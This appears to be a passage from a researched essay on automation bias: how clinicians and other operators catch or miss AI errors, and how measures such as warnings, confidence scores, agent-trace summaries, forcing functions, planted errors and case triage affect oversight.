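In both experiments, raising the stakes left the two kinds of mistake equally serious. A missed illness and a false diagnosis counted equally towards Johnson's accuracy target, and Haduong and Smith penalized both kinds of wrong answer equally. An ideal participant would have worked harder when the stakes rose but kept the same decision threshold. The results do not show how people respond when missing an AI's error becomes far worse than wrongly overriding the AI, as it often is in cancer screening.

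### Radiologists and the patient's record

Bernstein and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The analysis included five of the radiologists. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In three of the sessions, the radiologists also saw results that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. These results were right on 78 of the 90 X-rays (87%). The errors were four cancers marked normal and eight healthy chests marked abnormal.

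The researchers varied whether radiologists believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. In one session, a box also marked the suspicious area whenever the AI reported an abnormality. The table gives the radiologists' error rates on the 12 cases the AI got wrong.

| | No AI | Result kept | Result deleted | Result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed (4 cases) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
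| Healthy patients sent for a scan (8 cases) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

These are estimates from a statistical model. Five radiologists each read four cancers per session, for only 20 readings, so the increase amounts to roughly four to seven misses, up from one at most. But the same radiologists had found almost all of these cancers without AI, so the wrong advice probably caused most of the misses. When the AI was right, the radiologists were more accurate than without it.

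Bernstein and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an older mammography study by Alberdi and others. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of readers who used it reported the cancer, compared with 46% of readers without it.

Comparing the kept and deleted results gives a rare, though artificial, test of accountability. Radiologists went along with more of the AI's false alarms when they thought its result would stay on file (86.0% against 80.5%, p = 0.03). They also missed more cancers, though not significantly (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when its report is on record. This fits the formula for blame, in which a careful operator overrides less when going against the system is harder to defend. However, the difference in false alarms is only about two readings in 40.

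Haduong and Smith mention a similar finding from a survey of managers by Gazit and others. The pressure of responsibility overrode the managers' logical reasoning and made their reliance on AI less appropriate. The managers reported how they would behave, and nobody observed them at work.

In every session, the radiologists caught at least 67% of the cancers that the AI missed but no more than about 20% of its false alarms. This was partly because the false alarms were harder cases, since the radiologists had sent about half of those patients for a scan without any prompting. They may also have thought that an unnecessary scan was much less serious than a missed cancer.

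### Some false alarms are easier to dismiss

The type of error matters even among false alarms. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reading came from a commercial AI system in about half of the cases and from another radiologist in the rest. Second readers saw the first reader's marks and could confirm them, dismiss them or add their own.

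The radiologists dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms on benign macrocalcifications, which are coarse calcium deposits (29 of 46), 46% of those on the much finer microcalcifications (81 of 177), and 21% of those on benign masses (9 of 42). A radiologist can often recognise a coarse deposit as harmless on sight, whereas a harmless lump can look very much like a cancer. Recalling a woman with a suspicious lump may be the right decision even when the lump proves benign, so the 21% catch rate does not necessarily mean the radiologists were careless.

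After the researchers allowed for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when second readers were reviewing the AI's reading as when they were reviewing a colleague's. Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as greater scrutiny of the AI, but its mistakes may instead have been easier to spot. It marked some breast tissue in which two experts later saw nothing unusual, a mistake a radiologist would be unlikely to make.

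One result does provide evidence of greater scrutiny. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew that the first reader was an AI, and in 13.6% when they did not. The researchers randomized whether they knew. They had also briefed the second readers on the AI's performance and common failures, which gave them good reason to be wary.

Second readers improved accuracy far more when the AI read first than when a human did, but final accuracy was still lower. The AI alone was right 74.0% of the time, and second readers raised this to 80.8%. Human first readers were right 84.5% of the time, which left less to correct, and the final figure was 85.0%. Second readers were also sometimes too wary of the AI, and in 13 readings they dismissed a cancer that it had correctly marked.

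### Nurses and Joint Activity Testing

Misleading predictions had a more drastic effect on nurses in a study by Morey, Rayo and Woods, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. The researchers describe the study in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They developed Joint Activity Testing, which measures how well people perform with an AI when it does well, moderately and badly, instead of averaging over all cases.

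In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, notes highlighting relevant vital signs, both, or neither. Participants performed well if they reported high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others.

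When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, participants did 96% to 120% worse. These percentages are relative to how well participants separated emergencies from non-emergencies without AI, so a fall of 100% would mean that they no longer separated the two groups at all, and a larger fall would mean that they were more worried about the patients in less danger. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference, and the notes alone had a similar but weaker effect.

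The AI had trouble with cases that nurses handled easily without it, so the two should have been able to make up for each other's weaknesses, but a misleading prediction cancelled out the nurses' advantage. The follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods think the prediction changed how participants assessed the patient, not that participants were lazy or knowingly left the decision to the AI. If so, higher stakes may not help much, because people who are already trying have little extra effort to give.

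The figures describe the best and worst predictions, not typical ones, and with ten cases, a few patients determine each extreme. Nearly all the participants were students, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

### How a team can improve while missing more of the AI's errors

The strongest evidence from real patients favours AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without AI detected 73.8%. False alarms did not increase. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, some of which an earlier reading might have caught, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

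In this trial, unlike in the laboratory studies, a missed cancer harmed a real woman, sometimes irreversibly, and the radiologists were accountable for their decisions as usual. The software's mistakes also occurred at their natural rate, whereas Bernstein and colleagues planted the errors in their study. For a hospital deciding whether to adopt such a system, the trial is a better guide than an experiment made up of the AI's worst cases.

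But the trial compared two ways of running a screening programme and did not compare levels of vigilance. The software sorted the scans by risk, so that most went to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Sossavi and colleagues note that this roughly halved the workload without increasing recalls. The overall detection rates do not show how many of the software's own misses the radiologists caught.

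The two sets of findings are compatible. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the software marks 85 of the cancers. The figures below are invented, but they match the trial's overall detection rates to the nearest cancer. They also come close to the NHS readers' results on cancers that their software missed (71% found without AI and 39% with it).

| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
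| 85 cancers that the software marks | 63 | 75 |
| 15 cancers that the software misses | 11 | 6 |
| All 100 cancers | 74 | 81 |

The radiologists find 12 more of the cancers that the software marks and five fewer of those it misses. Seven more women get an early diagnosis, although the radiologists have become much worse at catching the software's errors. If the detection rate for marked cancers and the rate for unmarked cancers each stayed the same, the radiologists would find more cancers with the software than without it as long as it marked more than about 70% of them.

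A hospital with these results should keep the software. It should also want to know about the five cancers, because its radiologists would have diagnosed those women without AI. If the radiologists returned to their old detection rate on unmarked scans and kept the gains on marked ones, the team would find 86 cancers instead of 81.

Professionals can also lose some of the AI's benefit by overriding it too often. Sossavi and colleagues cite evidence from another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. When radiologists met to discuss disputed scans, they gave less weight to the AI's marks than to a colleague's.

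### Why averages can hide rare disasters

Average accuracy counts every mistake equally unless someone weights mistakes by harm. Suppose a team makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases without AI, one of them grave, and 50 with AI, three of them grave. Accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. But if a minor mistake counts as 1 unit of harm and a grave one as 500, total harm rises from 599 to 1,547.

The nursing results show how easily a good average could hide dangerous failures. If 95% of the AI's predictions on a ward were as helpful as the best in the study and 5% were as harmful as the worst, the nurses' average performance would improve by about 52%, based on the midpoints of the ranges in AI Frontiers. Yet in one case out of 20, they would be unable to tell an emergency from a non-emergency.

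Rare failures may also go unnoticed in a large trial. If the AI makes a certain dangerous error once in 10,000 cases, even the Swedish trial, with roughly 53,000 women in the AI group, would contain only about five of these errors. They would barely change the overall detection rate, and the researchers might not realise that the errors had a common cause.

Mistakes can also come all at once. A tired radiologist affects only the scans they read, but a fault in widely used software can affect every hospital that runs it. A system that misses 1% of cancers every month has the same annual average as one that misses none for 11 months and 12% in the month after a bad update. A monthly check would reveal an emergency only in the second case.

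### A law that relies on the human check

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limitations, override its output and stop it. The system's provider must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias. The article sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirement to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high risk systems*, the later date applies to medical devices, though the Commission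 may exempt them from requirements that duplicate medical device law. In *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*, St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues (2026) discuss a separate proposal to move medical devices to a different section of Annex I. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law's focus on providers, because the design of a system and the setting in which people use it also cause automation bias. Awareness may not be enough to prevent it. The students in Skitka's flight simulation knew that their aid was fallible but still followed about two-thirds of its wrong directives.

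## Ways to make errors easier to catch

Designers and employers can do more than tell operators about automation bias, since a warning doesn't change the advice or evidence operators have. They can teach operators where the recommender fails, give them better evidence about each case, or make them put more effort into checking. They can also change how often operators see errors, by planting wrong advice or by having them review only doubtful cases. Most of these measures take time, and several lead people to reject more good advice.

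### Teaching people where the recommender fails

An operator with a 99% reliable recommender has to handle an average of 10,000 cases to see 100 errors. A developer who has tested the recommender on 10,000 cases has already recorded about 100 errors and could show them to every new operator in an afternoon. This training helps only if the errors follow a pattern that people can recognise in new cases, and operators need retraining whenever an update changes which cases the recommender gets wrong.

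There is little direct evidence on such training. Explanations of the AI's faults helped the StarCraft II players studied by Druce and colleagues, but those faults were artificial and frequent. Showing trainees many failures might also make errors seem more common than they are. Anthis and colleagues found that people bid less to use an AI when they had seen it fail more often.

A written warning takes far fewer resources. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants played clinicians and sorted pictures of tissue as positive or negative, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave advice on the first 60 pictures. It was wrong about all ten pictures with one mix of cells and right about the other 50, so it was 83% reliable and the mix of cells fully predicted its errors. Participants then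 sorted 25 more pictures without the AI.

In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read neither. In the second experiment (198 people) and the third (243 people), some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third also had a group that read the warning but received no advice. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of picture that the AI got wrong.

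| | With AI advice | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: warning, never any advice | 4% | 6% |

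In the first experiment, the group told that the AI was "20% wrong" did significantly better than the group given no information, but only in the second half of the assisted phase. It did not differ significantly from the group told how accurate the AI was, although Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy. The "20% wrong" message did not noticeably increase false overrides, since all three groups made mistakes on only 1% to 2% of the pictures that the AI got right.

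The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment, but in the third it made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. Averaged over both experiments, it reduced acceptance of wrong advice from about 32% to 24%. Vicente and Matute also argue that the warning in the third experiment protected people after the advice stopped, because only the unwarned group still did significantly worse than people who had never had advice. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups, 15% against 24%, was not significant.

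These warnings told people that the AI made errors but not where. People hardly needed to be told how often, because students who received no information guessed that 22% of the advice was wrong, which was close to the truth. They still accepted 29% of the wrong advice, even though the errors were easy to see, as the 4% figure for people without advice shows. No group received a description of the pictures that the AI got wrong, although one sentence would have been enough. Adding such a group would test whether knowing where the AI fails works better than a general warning.

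### Showing how sure the recommender is

A confidence score gives the operator evidence about a single case. To help the operator catch errors, scores have to be lower when the recommendation is wrong. Developers usually want scores to be calibrated, which means that, for example, 90% of the recommendations made with 90% confidence are right. Calibration doesn't guarantee that scores are lower for wrong recommendations. If a recommender is right 99% of the time and reports 99% confidence on every case, it is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't use its scores to tell which recommendations are wrong.

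In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles, while people in a pilot study had been right on 26%. On eight puzzles, the labels were what the researchers call calibrated, meaning the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven, the high and low labels were reversed, and on the other five, the label was medium confidence.

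Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels matched the outcome and by 2 points when they were reversed. Reversed labels made people more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one, and they increased the rejection of correct advice even more. The researchers' index of that rejection, which rises as people who were wrong stick to their own answers more often, went from 0.54 to 6.29.

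The participants seem to have trusted the labels, accepting confident advice and ignoring hesitant advice. The 20-point gain is close to a best case, because the matching labels in effect revealed whether the AI was right. Real confidence scores are less informative. In Kelly and colleagues' test of elementary questions, most of the language models' failures included no expression of doubt.

Even good confidence scores make some errors harder to find. Suppose a 99% reliable recommender handles 1,000 cases and marks 50 as doubtful, including eight of its ten errors. The operator can find most of the errors by checking those 50 cases. But the other two errors are among the 950 confident recommendations, where an operator will find one error in 475 cases, compared with one in 100 without the scores. The confident label will also make those errors more persuasive.

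### Showing how an AI agent reached its answer

AI agents carry out a task in many steps, such as searching several websites, and an error in any step can spoil the result. Developers therefore often show users a trace, a record of the agent's plan, actions and observations. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested traces from a web-browsing agent in three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 people.

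The first study used the agent's existing trace, which participants found long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

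The second study compared three summaries of the trace. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants caught the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, and the flowchart emphasized process the most.

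For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the full trace and linked each item to the evidence. Participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time on errors that people caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
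| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display only because participants rejected none of the correct answers, compared with two with the old one. With so few participants, the time saved could also be due to chance.

The extra confidence may have come from green ticks beside the requirements that the agent reported meeting. The researchers added these ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement wrongly reported as met also got a tick. A display like this makes the agent's reasoning easier to follow but gives the operator no independent evidence. It also helps only if checking with it takes less effort than doing the task alone. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments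 with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only under that condition.

### Making people think before they accept

Operators often have the evidence they need but don't use it. A cognitive forcing function, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. Doctors used these to prevent diagnostic errors before Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied them to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

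In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately, and some of them also saw a note when the AI was unsure. Others had one of three forcing designs, which made them click a button to see the advice, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds for the advice to appear. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient. The last row is an estimate from the published averages.

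| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing raised the catch rate from 36% to 52%, but people who rejected the AI's answer often picked another wrong answer from a list of about ten. Even with forcing, people did much worse on these meals than people without AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and the note about uncertainty made no significant difference either.

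Overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing as without it, so the gain when the AI was wrong must have come with a loss when it was right. This trade-off would be worse with a more reliable AI. If forcing had the same effects with a 99% reliable AI, people would pick the right ingredient 19 percentage points more often in 1% of cases and about 5 points less often in the other 99%. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if a person's mistake did at least 26 times as much harm when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

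Forcing also takes time and effort. A 30-second wait on each of 100 scans would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's day. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Participants who liked and trusted the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking choose more correct replacement ingredients, but it did not significantly help others do so. Both groups got better at picking the ingredient to remove.

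Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. In a study by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists decided first but still made biased revisions in about a third of cases after seeing the AI's view.

People who already have an answer may also hold on to it too firmly. In ten datasets analysed in *Beyond AI advice*, people rejected 80% of the wrong advice that contradicted their own judgement, but also 66% of the right advice that did. Those rates give a d' (a measure of how well people told right advice from wrong) of only about 0.4, so their high catch rate came mainly from a general reluctance to change their minds.

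### An AI that argues the other side

Another way to make people think is to have the AI challenge them. In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment and politics. People could do this with about 80% accuracy alone. Participants answered first and then received one of three kinds of help. A "recommender" gave its answer and highlighted the words for and against it. An "analyzer" highlighted the words for and against every category and picked out two likely ones. A "devil's advocate" highlighted only the words against the participant's answer, even if the AI agreed with it, and suggested an alternative.

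The best kind of help depended on the AI's reliability. When the AI was 65% reliable, people made fewer mistakes on the items it got wrong if they had the analyzer or the devil's advocate instead of the recommender. But the devil's advocate also led to more mistakes on items the AI got right. When the AI was 90% reliable, people with the recommender had the highest final accuracy, and both alternatives led to more mistakes on items the AI got right. The 90% reliable AI was wrong about only two of the 20 items, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people caught its errors.

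Because the devil's advocate always objects, its objections contain no information about whether the person is wrong. People were right about 80% of the time, so roughly four out of five objections were to correct answers. An operator who hears such objections all day may learn to ignore them, as people do with frequent false alarms.

### Support that adapts to the person

If forcing helps in some cases and harms in others, a system could learn when to use it. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes a system by Buçinca and colleagues that chooses whether to show a full recommendation, give part of an explanation or withhold the answer. It bases the choice on the person's skill, how much they enjoy analytical thinking and how confident the AI is. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns which ones best achieve a goal.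 The goal can be accurate decisions now or the person's learning over time.

In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants chose exercise prescriptions for fictitious patients. Those who used the system trained for accuracy made significantly more correct decisions than those who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In many cases, they also did better than people working alone or the AI alone.

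If a system withholds advice when the AI is unsure, people will see fewer wrong recommendations, so their decisions can become more accurate even if they catch the same share of the errors they still see. That would be an improvement, but it would not necessarily mean that people had become better at recognising bad advice. The approach needs a test of each person's skill and many cases with known answers. Such cases would be easier to get for exercise prescriptions than for cancer screening, where some outcomes take years to emerge.

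### Planting errors

None of these methods makes errors more common. The complacency experiments suggested that people watch automation more closely when its reliability keeps changing, but no hospital would want software that regularly becomes less reliable. Many airports use a safer method called threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of passengers' bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many countries require it by law.

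The system tells screeners at once whether they have found or missed a planted image. It also gives feedback when a screener raises an alarm about a bag with no planted image, according to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005). Supervisors can use the results to measure each screener's catch rate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a system in which screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

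In the same paper's experiments, planted targets helped people find other rare targets. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that breast screening with planted known cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each case. This is a demanding comparison, because a second reader doubles the work, while planted cases add only a little.

Planting errors might only make people more willing to raise an alarm. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people searching for rare targets had both fewer hits and fewer false alarms, so making targets more common could increase both. The table uses the formula for the best threshold to show how much this could matter for an operator with a d' of 1.5 and a 99% reliable recommender, if a missed error is 20 times as bad as a false override. Adding 42 planted errors to every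 1,000 real cases would make about 5% of all the advice wrong, and the table assumes that the operator adjusts to that rate as though every error were real.

| Results on 1,000 real cases | No planted errors | 42 planted errors added |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 38% | 78% |
| False override rate | 3.5% | 24% |
| Real errors caught, out of 10 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| False overrides | 34 | 235 |

The operator would catch four more real errors but make about 200 more false overrides, when catching four errors is worth only 80. Planting errors would therefore harm an operator who already had the right threshold. It would help one who demanded too much evidence before overriding, or one who had stopped looking properly and now looked harder. Employers need to track false overrides as well as catches to tell which of these has happened.

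In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), Hunter, Moulange and colleagues propose planting errors in AI advice. They compare these "reliance drills" to the fake scam emails companies send to test staff. An organisation first decides what kind of mistake to plant and assesses the risk. It then runs the drill, checks for harm and retrains people who keep failing. In their example, an AI drafts doctors' emails to patients and inserts a small medical mistake into one email in a thousand. If the doctor tries to send it, the system blocks the email and points out the mistake.

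The researchers also warn that staff may become anxious, reject too much good advice or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. They also consider false advice too dangerous outside training in some settings, such as the command of nuclear weapons. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some projected threat images look unrealistic, which could make them less useful. A language model told to mislead a doctor may make quite different errors from one told to help.

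One planted error in a thousand is probably too few to measure an individual's catch rate. A doctor would have to send 30,000 emails to encounter 30 planted errors, and an estimate based on 30 cases could still be off by 18 percentage points. A hospital could pool the results of many doctors, but that would only measure the group's catch rate. Missing a single planted error is weak evidence of overreliance, because the doctor might have made the same mistake without AI.

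No published experiment appears to have tested whether planting wrong advice in operators' normal work helps them catch more of an AI's real errors. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with about 150 medical students but give no results. Joint Activity Testing, which AI Frontiers describes, is meant to reveal problems before a system goes into use, not to keep operators alert afterwards. The closest evidence is a coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which people fixed hidden defects more often straight after a visible failure than when a correct task came in between. If alertness fades that fast, planted errors would have to be frequent to help.

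### Sending people only some of the cases

Instead of adding errors, an organisation can stop sending the operator cases that are unlikely to contain one. Take the recommender that marks 50 of its 1,000 cases as doubtful, with eight of its ten errors among those 50. Suppose that an operator who reviews all 1,000 cases catches four errors and misses six. If the AI decides the 950 confident cases alone, its two errors there will get through. But the operator now has 20 times as long for each doubtful case, and about one in six of those recommendations is wrong, so errors are no longer rare. The operator only has to catch five of the eight errors for the team to do better than before.

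The AI could also withhold its recommendation on the doubtful cases. It gets 84% of them right, so an operator who would be right 90% of the time alone may do better without its influence, as the NHS readers did on the cancers their software missed. Withholding advice makes less sense if the operator is less accurate than the AI on those cases.

This arrangement has a weakness, because nobody reviews the cases where the AI is confident. If an update made the AI confident in some of its errors, the operator would never see them. Someone could audit a random sample, but after finding no errors in 300 cases, they could conclude only that the error rate was below about 1%, by the rule of three. That is nearly five times the rate in this example.

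*Beyond AI advice* tests a method that keeps a person on every case. One person and the AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, in areas such as medical diagnosis and misinformation. In all ten datasets, the method was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by an average of 4.5 percentage points. The second person decided 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

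This method improves overall accuracy but doesn't help people catch the AI's errors. When the AI was right, which was 77% of the time, the team was 10 points more accurate than people with advice. When the AI was wrong, the team was 12 points less accurate. People and the AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases, and the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid rare disasters may therefore prefer a different method.

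The main objection to letting an AI decide alone is that nobody may be accountable for its mistakes. *Beyond AI advice* points out that a human expert can be held legally and ethically responsible, but an algorithm cannot. Vicente and Matute note that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing, particularly when these significantly affect their lives. The accountability objection implies that a radiologist should look at all 1,000 scans, even if the extra 950 checks rarely find anything.

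However, a person can be formally responsible for a check they have little chance of doing well. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that the usual way of summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability". If a radiologist has to approve 950 recommendations of which two are wrong, the hospital can blame the radiologist for those two, but the patients are hardly any safer. The managers who chose the software and decided which cases needed a human check have more control over the result.

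Research with mock jurors suggests that how much a radiologist is blamed for a missed finding depends partly on how the work is organised. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein reported that jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's feedback. Reading it both before and after takes longer but reduces the radiologist's liability. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein reported that jurors blamed radiologists less when they knew the AI's error rates. A hospital that measures those rates can use them to decide which cases need a person and to explain that decision in court.
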